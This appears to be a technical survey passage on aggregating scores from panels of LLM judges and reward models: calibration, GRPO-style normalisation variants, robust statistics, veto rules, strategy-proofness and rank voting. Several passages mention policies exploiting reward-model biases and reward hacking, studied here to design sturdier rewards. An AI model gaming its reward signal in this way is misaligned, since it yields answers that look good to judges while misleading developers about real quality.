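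Isotonic regression can learn the mapping by fitting a curve that never falls as the member's score rises. Suppose people prefer answers that a judge rates 3 to a baseline answer 40% of the time, answers it rates 4 45% of the time, and answers it rates 5 80% of the time. Those percentages replace the ratings, so a rise from 4 to 5 counts seven times as much as a rise from 3 to 4.

Calibration can also reduce the influence of a bad evaluator, which z-scores can't do. If a member's scores have no relation to the target, its curve is almost flat, so its calibrated scores barely vary. The same happens to a member that tends to rank answers in the wrong order, because the curve can't slope downwards. In the running example, calibration would remove most of C's influence if people agreed with A and B, and most of A's and B's influence if people agreed with C.

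The developer needs labels to fit the calibration curve, and the curve holds only for answers similar to the labeled ones. Reinforcement learning changes the answers, so a curve fitted before training may be wrong by the end. Calibrating over a whole dataset also doesn't remove a member's offsets on particular prompts. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* represents a calibrated score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the member's offset for that prompt, and an error. The offsets cancel when answers to the same prompt are compared by their mean scores, but they still affect comparisons by median or minimum.

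Some evidence from image models suggests that calibration helps. *Follow-Your-Preference++* found that models trained with an ensemble of averaged ranks could still exploit the reward models' biases, and that a calibrated ensemble reduced this exploitation.

### Normalising summed rewards in reinforcement learning

GRPO, as described earlier, normalises only the total reward R within each group:

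advantage = (R − average of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Every reward has the same divisor, so the division doesn't change the balance between them.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, published in January, normalise each reward separately before adding. If z₁ to z_K are an answer's within-prompt z-scores on K rewards, and w₁ to w_K are the weights the developer chose, the sum is

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_K z_K

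GDPO then normalises these sums across the whole training batch, so that advantages don't grow as the developer adds rewards. In their translation experiments, Ichihara and colleagues normalised each reward separately in the same way.

Liu and colleagues were mainly concerned with lost information. Suppose a group has two answers, each scored on two pass-or-fail tests, and one answer fails both. If the other answer passes one test, the total rewards are 0 and 1, and if it passes both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the same pair of advantages in each case. GDPO's sums are twice as large in the second case, so passing both tests produces a stronger training signal than passing one.

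One experiment compared GRPO and GDPO by training two Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward scored correctness from −3 to 3, and the other gave 0 or 1 for format. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and the share of its answers in the right format was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. GDPO's gains over GRPO were smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

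Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The smaller model then got the format right 0% of the time, down from 4.7% before training. A likely reason is that the correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward. When all the answers in a group are equally correct, only format distinguishes them, and the division scales up that small difference to match those in other groups. Without the division, groups that differ in correctness have much larger advantages, which outweigh the format signal.

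Hu and colleagues proposed a different change, CorrGRPO, in September 2026. They start from the fact that GRPO's divisor is the square root of the sum of all the covariances between rewards, including each reward's variance. In their three-reward example, the third reward's variance supplies 91.1% of that sum, so the strong correlation between the other two hardly affects the divisor. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations:

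advantage = (R − average of R) / √(sum of all correlations between rewards)

Each reward that varies within the group now contributes 1 to the sum, plus its correlations with the others. In the example, the divisor falls from 3.94 to 2.32, so every advantage in the group grows by 70%.

The numerator is still the raw total, so the relative weights of the rewards stay as they were. The third reward keeps its effective weight of 93%. The running example has the same outcome:

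| Answer | GRPO | CorrGRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | −1.51 | −3.92 | 0.65 |
| x | 0.09 | 0.23 | 1.61 |
| y | 0.12 | 0.32 | −1.02 |
| z | 1.30 | 3.37 | −1.24 |

GRPO and CorrGRPO both push the model towards z, and CorrGRPO pushes harder. If C's scores were spread ten times wider, GRPO's advantages would hardly change, while CorrGRPO's would grow about tenfold. A developer who wants to stop a member with a wide scale from dominating should rescale its scores before applying either divisor.

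CorrGRPO nevertheless did well in Hu and colleagues' experiments. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with seven rewards and measured the share of programs that passed every test, averaged over four benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.3% with GRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 51.5% with CorrGRPO. CorrGRPO also scored highest at the three smaller sizes, beating GRPO by 0.8 to 2.3 points. On two tool-calling benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 58.3% with GRPO and 61.0% with CorrGRPO.

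The coding result is weak evidence about dominance because all seven rewards already lay between 0 and 1 before weighting. Part of the gain may come from how CorrGRPO handles small differences. When only one reward varies within a group, GRPO scales up its differences to a standard deviation of 1, however small they are. CorrGRPO divides by 1 in that case, so the differences keep their original size.

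### When rescaling amplifies noise

Suppose an evaluator scores four answers at 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. Its within-prompt z-scores are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, and 1.73 is the highest possible with four answers. If this evaluator joins the running example and scores w at 0.51, w's total rises to 2.38 and x's falls to 1.03, so a difference of 0.01 that may be pure noise changes the winner.

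Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain the problem by splitting each reward into true quality and noise. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt's rewards the same total variance, whatever the mix of quality and noise. If the true quality of the answers has a variance of 0.01 and the noise a variance of 0.04, noise makes up 80% of the variance in the normalised rewards.

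They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on scores from a reward model, with and without the division. Removing the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o judges answers to general requests, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative writing prompts from another benchmark, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. The division made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards on math problems, where the checker adds no noise. These experiments used a single reward model, but in a panel the same noise would reduce the other members' influence.

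Li and colleagues also rewarded answers for differing from one another, multiplying the quality reward by the diversity reward instead of adding the two. Multiplication makes the units irrelevant, because doubling one reward doubles every product. The AlpacaEval win rate was 55.2% with multiplication and 53.2% when they normalised the two rewards and added them. But the product depends on each reward's zero point, so the free constant in a Bradley-Terry score can change which answer wins.

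A small difference in scores sometimes reflects a large difference in quality. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the example of a text-similarity score that can exceed 0.9 both for an answer with one mistake and for an answer with ten. Its method stretches such scores within each group so that the difference counts. The paper also warns that stretching alone could give full credit to the best answer in a group where every answer fails an essential requirement. Within-prompt z-scores have the same weakness because they discard the information that all the answers were bad.

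A developer can tell noise from real differences by having an LLM judge score the same answers several times. If repeated scores for one answer vary as much as scores for different answers, stretching the judge's scale would mostly amplify noise. A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so the developer would have to compare versions trained with different random seeds, or use labels.

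A simple safeguard is to set a minimum for the divisor. With a minimum of 0.05, the nearly constant evaluator adds only 0.15 to w and subtracts 0.05 from the other answers, so x wins again. Dividing by an evaluator's typical within-prompt standard deviation over the whole dataset has a similar effect, because scores that are nearly equal on a prompt stay close together after scaling. Neither method can show whether an evaluator with widely spread scores judges answers well.

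*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that safety rules with more evenly spread ratings tended to be less accurate. A Llama model rated about 70,000 pairs of answers against ten rules. The study then compared each rule's accuracy in identifying the answer people preferred with the entropy of its ratings, which is highest when the model uses every rating equally often. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93.

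ENCORE therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to e^(−H/2), where H is its entropy. A rule whose entropy is 1 higher than another's gets about 61% as much weight. Entropy differs from variance, since a judge that gives half the answers 0 and half 1 has a large variance for that scale but low entropy. The finding may also not hold for a panel of different judges, because it comes from one model applying ten rules. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a member whose scores have little spread is the noisy one.

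### Rewards that are easy to earn

Normalisation can't stop a reward from dominating if it is much easier to earn than the others. Liu and colleagues trained models on math problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (units of text). Each reward was 0 or 1. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, and its correctness fell at first.

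GDPO recovered more of the lost accuracy. On problems from AIME, a US math competition, the model was right 29.8% of the time before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. So even with separate normalisation, training did not improve accuracy on these problems, although far fewer answers were too long. Once every answer in a group meets the length limit, the length reward no longer varies and its effective weight is zero, so scores from late in training would not show its earlier influence.

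Lowering the weight of the easy reward had surprisingly little effect at first. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and reduced the weight on length to 0.75 and then 0.5. The share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it rose clearly only when the weight on length reached 0.25.

Changing the reward itself worked better. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to answers that were also correct, so the model couldn't earn it with short wrong answers. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's 55.4% before training, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and 29.2% of answers were too long.

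## Choosing how to combine scores: mean, median, trimmed mean and conservative rules

Even when all members use the same scale, one odd score can move the combined result, and how far it moves depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose four judges score an answer 6, 7, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a fifth judge can give any score on the scale. In a second case, the four judges are split and give 2, 2, 8 and 8. The table shows the range of results the fifth judge can produce.

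| Rule | Breakdown point | Others give 6, 7, 7, 8 | Others give 2, 2, 8, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/5 | 5.6 to 7.6 | 4 to 6 |
| Mean without the top and bottom score | 2/5 | 6.67 to 7.33 | 4 to 6 |
| Median | 3/5 | always 7 | 2 to 8 |
| Minimum | 1/5 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 2 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1/5 | 1.48 to 6.93 | −1.6 to 1.53 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1/5 | 2.73 to 6.45 | 0.65 to 2.68 |

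The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of members that can move the result without limit by reporting arbitrary values. It comes from robust statistics, which assumes that scores are unbounded. If the developer clips every score to between 0 and 10, most of these results stay within those limits, and the ranges in the table are more informative than the breakdown points. The median has the highest breakdown point in the table, but in the split panel it lets the fifth judge move the result further than any other rule does.

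### What one member can do to the mean

If the other members' scores average m and one member reports t, the mean of all n scores is

mean = m + (t − m)/n

When scores have no bounds, one member can therefore set the mean to any value. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Sparse Voting* that a voter who wants the mean to be x only has to report n times x, minus the sum of the other scores. In the first case above, a fifth score of 17 would raise the mean to 9.

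On a bounded scale, one member can move the mean by at most the range divided by the panel size, which is 10/5 = 2 points for five members scoring from 0 to 10. No rule that returns the shared score whenever all members agree has a smaller maximum. If five scores of 0 are changed to 10 one at a time, the result has to get from 0 to 10 in five steps, so at least one step must be 2 points or more.

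Many judges fail only some of the time. Acharya and colleagues give a formula for the mean's average bias in that case. If judge i fails on a fraction αᵢ of answers and gives them an average score of μᵢ, and the correct score is y, then

bias = [α₁(μ₁ − y) + … + αₙ(μₙ − y)] / n

In the earlier example, a parser entered a zero and the mean of three judges fell from 4 to 2.67. If this happens on a third of such answers, the average bias is only −0.44 points, although each affected answer loses 1.33 points and the others lose none.

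### When the mean is the best choice

The mean is hard to improve on when the members' errors are unbiased, independent, similar in size and rarely extreme. If five members have normally distributed errors of this kind, the median's variance is about 43% higher than the mean's. Averaging the scores after dropping the top and bottom ones gives a variance about 14% higher than the mean's. Acharya and colleagues also found that the mean did slightly better when they added unbiased normal noise to judges' scores.

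The mean has lower variance than the median when errors are normally distributed, but heavier tails can reverse this. With errors from a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a normal one, the median of a large panel has half the variance of the mean.

The mean also works less well when some members are noisier than others. Suppose three members have independent errors with variances of 1, 1 and 4. The plain mean has an error variance of 0.67, while the mean of the two better members has a variance of 0.5. Weighting each member by one over its error variance lowers this to 0.44, so the weak member is worth keeping if its weight is small. The developer needs labels to estimate those variances.

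### The median and its weak spot

In a panel with an odd number of members, a single member can move the median only within the range between the two middle scores of the others. If the others give 6, 7, 7 and 8, the median is 7 whatever the remaining member gives. If they give 2, 2, 8 and 8, that member can set the median anywhere from 2 to 8, which is most of the scale.

A larger panel doesn't fix this. Allouah and colleagues prove it for a panel of any size by having half of the other voters report one value and half report another, so the last voter determines the median. Judges can split this way when a rubric allows two readings, for example if half of them treat a polite refusal as a safe answer and half as a failure. With five judges, the mean is much steadier, since the fifth judge can move it only from 4 to 6.

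When a panel has an even number of members, developers usually compute the median by averaging the two middle scores. If three judges give 6, 7 and 9, a fourth can move the median anywhere from 6.5 to 8.

Allouah and colleagues propose a modified median that limits each voter's effect. The result is the value z that minimises

z²/(2L) + |z − s₁| + … + |z − sₙ|

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores, measured from a default value, and L is the most that adding or removing one voter can change the result. The first term pulls the result towards the default, and a very large L gives back the ordinary median. With a default of 5 and L = 1, the fifth judge can move the result of the split panel only from 4 to 6. But the pull towards the default has a cost when the others agree. If they give 6, 7, 7 and 8, a fifth score of 0 now lowers the result to 6, whereas the ordinary median would stay at 7.

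### The trimmed mean

Dropping the g highest and g lowest scores and averaging the rest raises the breakdown point to (g + 1)/n. When g = 1, one member can move the result by at most the gap between the others' highest and lowest scores, divided by n − 2. This limit is 0.67 points in the first case and 2 in the second. If the others' scores covered the whole scale, the limit would be 3.33, which is worse than the mean's limit of 2 because the trimmed mean averages fewer scores.

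A trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom scores is the same as the median in a panel of three or four, since the median of four scores is the average of the middle two. It is a separate option only for panels of five or more.

Acharya and colleagues object that a trimmed mean requires the developer to know in advance how many members will fail. Suppose three sound judges give 6, 7 and 7 while two faulty ones give 10. Dropping one score from each end leaves 7, 7 and 10, which average 8, the same as the plain mean, while the median is 7. Dropping too many scores wastes sound ones.

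The median and the trimmed mean tend to ignore a member that consistently scores higher or lower than the rest, even if it ranks answers correctly. This is another reason to correct such offsets before using either rule.

### Conservative rules and the lone dissenter

The minimum lets a single member block an answer but not promote one, so its breakdown point of 1/n applies only to downward moves. The minimum can rise without limit only if every member overrates the answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) argues for using the minimum because the combined score doesn't overrate an answer as long as at least one member doesn't.

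This asymmetry is reasonable in best-of-n, because if the rule wrongly blocks one good answer out of 16, another good one may still win, but if it wrongly promotes a bad answer, the user gets it. The argument is much weaker when the same member blocks the same kind of answer every time. Suppose five members have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and one of them scores every answer 2 points too low. That member sets the minimum on about 79% of answers, compared with 20% if all five were alike.

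A softer option is to subtract a penalty for disagreement. Coste and colleagues use

combined score = mean − λ × variance

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the variance is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. Among the values they tried for best-of-n, λ = 0.5 worked best.

To see what one member can do, measure all scores from the value on which the others agree. One of k members reports t and the rest report 0. The mean is t/k and the variance is t²(k − 1)/k², so the combined score is

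t/k − λt²(k − 1)/k²

With k = 5 and λ = 0.5, this becomes 0.2t − 0.08t². A member that overrates the answer can raise the result by at most 0.125, at t = 1.25, and lowers it once t exceeds 2.5. A member that underrates the answer can lower the result without limit. A score 5 points below the others lowers it by 3 points, and a score 10 points below lowers it by 10, the same as taking the minimum. Larger gaps, which are possible with unbounded reward models, lower the result more than taking the minimum would.

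Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, subtract a multiple β of the standard deviation instead. The same calculation gives

t/k − β|t|√(k − 1)/k

Both terms now grow in proportion to t, so whether overrating raises the result depends on β. If β is below 1/√(k − 1) (0.5 for five members, 0.71 for three), overrating always raises the result, and by an unlimited amount if scores are unbounded. Above that value, overrating always lowers the result when the other members agree exactly. With five members and β = 1, a score 10 points above the others lowers the result by 2 points, and a score 10 points below lowers it by 6. When the others already disagree a little, slight overrating can still raise it. In the first case in the table, the result is 6.37 if the fifth judge gives 7 and reaches 6.45 if it gives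 about 7.9.

Under both penalties, a member can cause an answer to be rejected by scoring it far above the other members' scores. Suppose all five members give one answer a 3, while a second answer gets four 3s and a 10. No member scores the second answer lower than the first, but its combined score is 0.48 under the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 and 1.6 under the standard deviation penalty with β = 1, against 3 for the first answer under either. This is useful if the 10 comes from a flaw in one reward model, and harmful if the 10 reflects a real strength that the other members missed. Taking the minimum avoids this effect, since both answers would score 3.

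The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. For scores of 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, the mean is 7 and the penalty with λ = 0.5 is 0.2. Multiplying every score by 10 raises the mean tenfold, to 70, but the penalty a hundredfold, to 20. A value of λ from one paper therefore means little for reward models with a different spread, whereas β carries over because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the scores.

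### Giving a member a veto on purpose

A veto can make sense when the developer chooses which evaluator has it and what it covers. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu et al., 2026) describes one designed for training image generators. The main reward model learned from about 5 million human votes comparing images. Two other rewards check whether the image contains what the user requested and whether it leaves out what the user would not want.

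After a first round of training, Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures and found two recurring ones. The model added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style. They wrote a detector for each, in the form of questions to an LLM judge that can see images. If z is the image's normalised preference score, the score after the veto is

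z − v × max(z, 0)

where v is 1 if any detector that applies to the prompt finds its fault, and 0 otherwise. A positive score drops to zero, which is the average for the training batch, and a negative score stays as it was. The other two rewards are unaffected. An image with a preference score of 1.5 and 0.3 from the other rewards would fall from 1.8 to 0.3, so it could still beat a poor image with no detected fault.

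A detector's veto is much narrower here than the one the minimum gives every member. It can only cancel a favorable score from the preference model, and only on prompts where the fault it detects matters. The model being trained earns no reward just for avoiding those faults.

Ban and colleagues compared this veto with adding the detectors' verdicts as another reward. When they used their own preference model in training, an LLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, preferred the trained model's images to the original model's 63.5% of the time with the veto and 52.6% with the added reward. When they used PickScore, a public preference model, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%. Limiting each detector to relevant prompts made almost no difference with PickScore, but with their own preference model the win rate was only 55.9% without that limit.

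The evidence that the veto improves on having no detectors is weaker. Models trained without detectors won 64.2% and 58.1% of comparisons, slightly more than those with the veto. The models won for different reasons, with clean text accounting for 9% of wins with the veto and 3% without. Averaging the weights of the two models raised the win rates to 66.0% and 62.6%. All these results come from a single random seed.

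### Resistance to strategic reporting

An odd score may be an accident, but a member may also misreport deliberately. For example, a company could tune a judge to exaggerate its assessment of a competitor's model. A rule is strategy-proof if no member can bring the result closer to its preferred value by reporting a different one.

The mean fails this test. If a voter prefers 7.4 and the others report 6, 7, 7 and 8, an honest report gives a mean of 7.08, while reporting 9 gives 7.4. Under the median, a voter who wants a higher result gains nothing by exaggerating upward, because the middle score doesn't change. Reporting a score below the median could only lower the result.

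Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, shows that few other rules have this property. The theorem assumes that the options lie on a line and that each voter has one favourite point and likes results less the further they are from it in either direction. Under these assumptions, every rule that is strategy-proof, treats all voters alike and never picks a result that everyone would want to change is a median of the votes and some fixed ballots. There must be fewer fixed ballots than voters.

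The minimum belongs to this family of strategy-proof rules. With five votes and four fixed ballots at 0, the median of the nine numbers is the lowest vote. A strategy-proof rule can therefore give each member a veto. A harsh member gains nothing by exaggerating under the minimum, because its honest vote already decides the result.

Fixed ballots can also limit how far one judge can move the median. If the developer places them at 2, 4, 6 and 8, the fifth judge can move the result from 6 to 7 in the first case and from 4 to 6 in the second. With these ballots, no single judge can move the result by more than 2 points, the same limit as the mean, and the rule remains strategy-proof. The modified median of Allouah and colleagues behaves similarly because its extra term acts like fixed ballots spread evenly along the scale.

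El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, note that the median's strategy-proofness disappears when an even panel averages its two middle scores. If two voters prefer 4 and 6, honest reports give 5, but the first voter can get 4 by reporting 2. Strategy-proofness also doesn't protect against a company that wants the highest possible score for its own model. The company's favourite point is 10, so a report of 10 counts as honest in Moulin's sense, and in the split panel it raises the median to 8. The theorem also doesn't address the usual danger in reinforcement learning, which is that training produces answers the judges misjudge.

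### Combining scores for several attributes

Judges often score several attributes of an answer at once, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. The developer can take the median of each attribute separately, or use the geometric median, which Acharya and colleagues recommend. It is the point z that minimises

‖z − s₁‖ + … + ‖z − sₙ‖

where s₁ to sₙ are the judges' lists of scores and ‖z − s₁‖ is the straight-line distance between z and the first list. To find it, a program starts from the mean and gives each judge a weight of one divided by its distance from the current point. It then moves to the weighted mean and repeats both steps until the point settles.

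El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe the geometric median as a balance of forces in which every voter, here a judge, pulls with the same strength regardless of distance. A voter therefore can't change the result by moving its report directly away from the geometric median, as Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020) note in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*. The geometric median has the same breakdown point as the median, so in a panel of three it withstands one faulty judge but not two. With only one attribute, the two rules are identical, and the geometric median has the same weakness in a split panel.

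Acharya and colleagues argue that the geometric median is better than a per-attribute median because it can respond to scores that look normal on each attribute but are strange in combination. In their illustration, three sound judges give scores close to the truth, (2.5, 2.5), and a faulty judge gives (0, 5). But the per-attribute median handles this case too. Suppose the sound judges give (2.4, 2.6), (2.5, 2.4) and (2.7, 2.5):

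| Rule | Result | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1.90, 3.13) | 0.87 |
| Geometric median | (2.40, 2.60) | 0.14 |
| Per-attribute median | (2.45, 2.55) | 0.07 |

Taking the median for each attribute limits the effect of faulty scores without having to identify them as outliers. Three judges agree closely on each attribute, so one extreme score can't move the median far.

The geometric median has an advantage over the per-attribute median when small errors by sound judges combine with larger errors by faulty ones. Suppose the truth is (2, 2, 2), and three sound judges each overrate a different attribute by one point, giving (3, 2, 2), (2, 3, 2) and (2, 2, 3). Two faulty judges give (5, 5, 5). Every attribute has two 2s, a 3 and two 5s, so the per-attribute median is (3, 3, 3), at a distance of 1.73 from the truth. The geometric median is about (2.75, 2.75, 2.75), at a distance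 of 1.31. Acharya and colleagues show that if all but a fraction α of the judges are within a distance r of the truth, and α is below one half, the geometric median is within r(1 − α)/√(1 − 2α) of the truth. In this example the limit is 1.34, and it would not grow if the judges scored more attributes.

In experiments with injected faults, the per-attribute median performed about as well as the geometric median on most kinds of fault, but did worse when faulty judges gave random extreme scores on each attribute. Without injected faults, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's.

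El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out another weakness of the per-attribute median. If three voters report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the per-attribute median is (0, 0, 0), while the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This could happen in a judge panel when three judges check an answer for three faults and each finds a different one. The per-attribute median would then be zero for every fault, even though each judge found one.

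The geometric median can let one judge dominate because it depends on the units of the attributes. An attribute with a wide scale contributes most of the distance. Suppose three judges score one attribute from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 5, and give (40, 1), (50, 5) and (60, 1). Goel and Hann-Caruthers state that if three points form a triangle with an angle of at least 120°, the geometric median is the point at that angle. Here the angle at (50, 5) is about 136°, so the result is (50, 5). The second judge decides both scores, although the other two agreed on 1 for the second attribute. If the first attribute is rescaled to run from 0 to 5, the result for the second attribute falls to 1.29. The per-attribute median gives 1 for the second attribute in either case.

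The per-attribute median is also more resistant to strategic reporting. Goel and Hann-Caruthers cite a proof that, with two attributes and an odd number of voters, the only efficient, strategy-proof rules that treat voters alike are per-attribute medians. This holds when each voter wants the result as close as possible to their own point, in straight-line distance. They also calculate that the total distance from the per-attribute median to the voters' points is at most 12% greater than the smallest possible total with three voters, and at most 20% greater with five. This bound approaches 41% as the number of voters grows.

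El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that there is no limit to the factor by which a voter can gain from misreporting under the geometric median. The worst cases occur only when the other votes lie almost on a line and the strategic voter's favourite point is in a very particular place. They also show that the gain is limited when there are many voters whose reports are drawn independently from a smooth distribution, but a panel of three or five judges is too small to rely on that result.

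## Combining ranks or votes in place of scores

If the developer keeps only each member's ranking of the answers, a member can't gain influence from a wide scale or an extreme score. In the running example, C could score z at 600 instead of 6, and z would still rank first on C's list. A member that ranks n answers without ties uses each rank from 1 to n once, so every member's ranks have the same spread. C's effective weight falls from 116% on raw scores to −80% on ranks, because A and B now outvote it.

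Ranks discard how much better one answer is than another, which can lower accuracy. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured this effect for a single judge that scores answers against many criteria. With Mistral-7B as the judge, averaging the raw scores put 75.3% of groups of answers in exactly the right order on one dataset, compared with 66.0% for a method that used only the order on each criterion. With the stronger Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 84.9% and 84.7%. On a harder dataset, Qwen did slightly better with order alone.

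Fan and colleagues' own method is a compromise that keeps the differences between scores but caps them. It divides all the scores in a group into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and clips every score to the range between the two medians. This gave the best results with both judges on both datasets. When they used clipped scores as the reward in GRPO, a model's score on a writing benchmark rose from 43.3 to 52.2, whereas training with raw scores raised it to 45.8. They did not train a model with the order-only method.

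### Four ways to combine rankings

In a Borda count over n answers, each judge gives n − 1 points to their first choice, n − 2 to their second, and so on down to zero for the last. An answer therefore gets one point from a judge for each rival ranked below it. Mean rank produces the same order, because with k judges an answer with a Borda total of B has a mean rank of n − B/k.

In pairwise majority, an answer beats another if more judges rank it higher. The answer that beats the most others wins, a rule known as Copeland's method. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) traces the idea to the 13th-century writer Ramon Llull and applies it to translations. Its LLM judge compares each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the translation it reads first.

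A third option is the median of each answer's ranks. In the running example, the results are:

| Answer | Ranks from A, B and C | Borda points | Contests won | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1, 2, 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| x | 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| y | 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| z | 4, 4, 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Answer x wins under Borda and beats every rival head to head, but it ties with w on median rank. Ties are common under the median because it can take only a few values. A majority vote, in which each judge names one favorite, produces no winner here because A names w, B names x and C names z. Majority voting works better when there are only two options.

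Pairwise majority can also fail to produce a winner. If three judges rank three answers as w > x > y, x > y > w, and y > w > x, then w beats x, x beats y, and y beats w, each by two votes to one. The developer then needs another rule, such as the Kemeny rule, which chooses the order that contradicts the fewest of the judges' pairwise preferences.

None of these methods protects against noise in nearly equal scores. Suppose the nearly constant evaluator from earlier joins the panel, scoring w at 0.51 and the other answers at 0.50. If tied answers share their Borda points, it gives w 3 points and the others 1 each. Then w beats x by 8 points to 7, so a difference of 0.01 decides the winner, as it did with z-scores. Treating very close scores as ties would prevent this.

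Votes can also reintroduce differences in scale if some count more than others. *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) had 20 language models judge one another's advice on personal conflicts. A judge could call one answer better or much better, and the ranking formula counted "much better" as three wins. If the developer pools all the verdicts, a judge that always says "much better" has three times the influence of one that never does. Judges that often said "much better" tended to distinguish less clearly between the models. Taking a majority vote on each comparison before ranking gave the same verdict 75.3% of the time when the two answers swapped places, compared with 68.5% for averaging the ratings and 49.2% for the average single judge.

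### What one member can do by misranking

C can still change the Borda winner in the running example by misreporting its order. A and B together give w and x 5 points each, y 2 and z none. If C moves x from third place to last, w gets 1 point from C and wins by 6 to 5. But w is C's last choice, so C gains nothing. C also can't elect y or z. Only one answer can be last on C's list, so either w or x gets at least 6 points, while y can get at most 5 and z at most 3. Under pairwise majority, C has the same limited power, since its vote decides only the comparison between w and x.

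Under a Borda count, which here gives 3 points for first place down to 0 for last, one judge can overrule two that agree completely. Suppose two judges rank four answers q, p, r, s, and a third ranks them p, q, r, s. These rankings give q 8 points and p 7. If the third judge moves q to last place, q falls to 6 and p wins. This can also happen by accident, for example if a parser can't read the judge's score for q and enters a zero. Under pairwise majority or median rank, q wins whatever the third judge does, because the other two both rank it first.

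When k judges each rank n answers, one judge can move an answer's mean rank by at most (n − 1)/k places. With 16 answers and three judges, the limit is 5 places, which is often enough to change the winner.

Multiplying ranks can give every member a veto. *Inductive Bias Extraction and Matching for LLM Prompts* (2025) numbers the ranks from 0 to n − 1 and multiplies each answer's ranks together. If the worst answer gets 0, a single last place makes the product zero, so C alone would give w a zero in the running example. Starting the numbering at 1 would remove the veto. On a task of ranking answer options, multiplying ranks did better than summing ranks, summing scores or multiplying scores, but the members were different metrics for one task rather than different judges.

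### How weak answers and near-copies change the result

The third judge's power over q depends on the two weak answers, r and s, because each one lets the judge rank q one place lower. If the developer had sampled only p and q, q would have won by 2 points to 1. With r added, the judge can force a tie at 4 points each by ranking q last. With s added as well, ranking q last makes p win.

Adding near-copies of an answer can change a Borda result even when every judge ranks honestly. Suppose the running example also includes two slightly worse versions of w, and every judge ranks them directly below w. Each copy gives w a point from all three judges, but gives x a point only from B and C. The totals become 11 for w and 10 for x, so w wins, although every judge still ranks w and x in the same order as before. Under pairwise majority, x still beats every other answer.

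Combining ranks or votes can make the answer with the highest combined reward depend on which other answers the model happened to write. This is a practical concern in best-of-n and GRPO, where a model writes all the candidates and often repeats itself.

The problem also affects ordinary reward models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that, in an idealised setting with unlimited data, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their average chance of beating other answers, which is a form of the Borda count. *Differential Voting* (2026) notes that this method can therefore fail to put an answer first even if it beats every other answer head to head, whereas the Copeland and Kemeny rules always put such an answer first. A developer who trains one reward model on comparisons from several judges is in effect using something close to a Borda count.

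Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, tested how near-copies affect such training. They used GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the resulting preferences gave the highest average reward to descriptions focused on romance. When they added near-copies of some descriptions, those focused on art got the highest average reward instead. They then gave less weight to descriptions that had similar ones in the dataset, and the copies hardly changed the rewards. They tested only one prompt, chosen to show the problem, so the results don't show how common it is.

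### Equal steps in rank

Adding ranks assumes that each step in rank represents the same difference in quality, both within one judge's list and across judges. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025), which describes Borda scoring for LLM judges, lists this assumption among the method's limitations.

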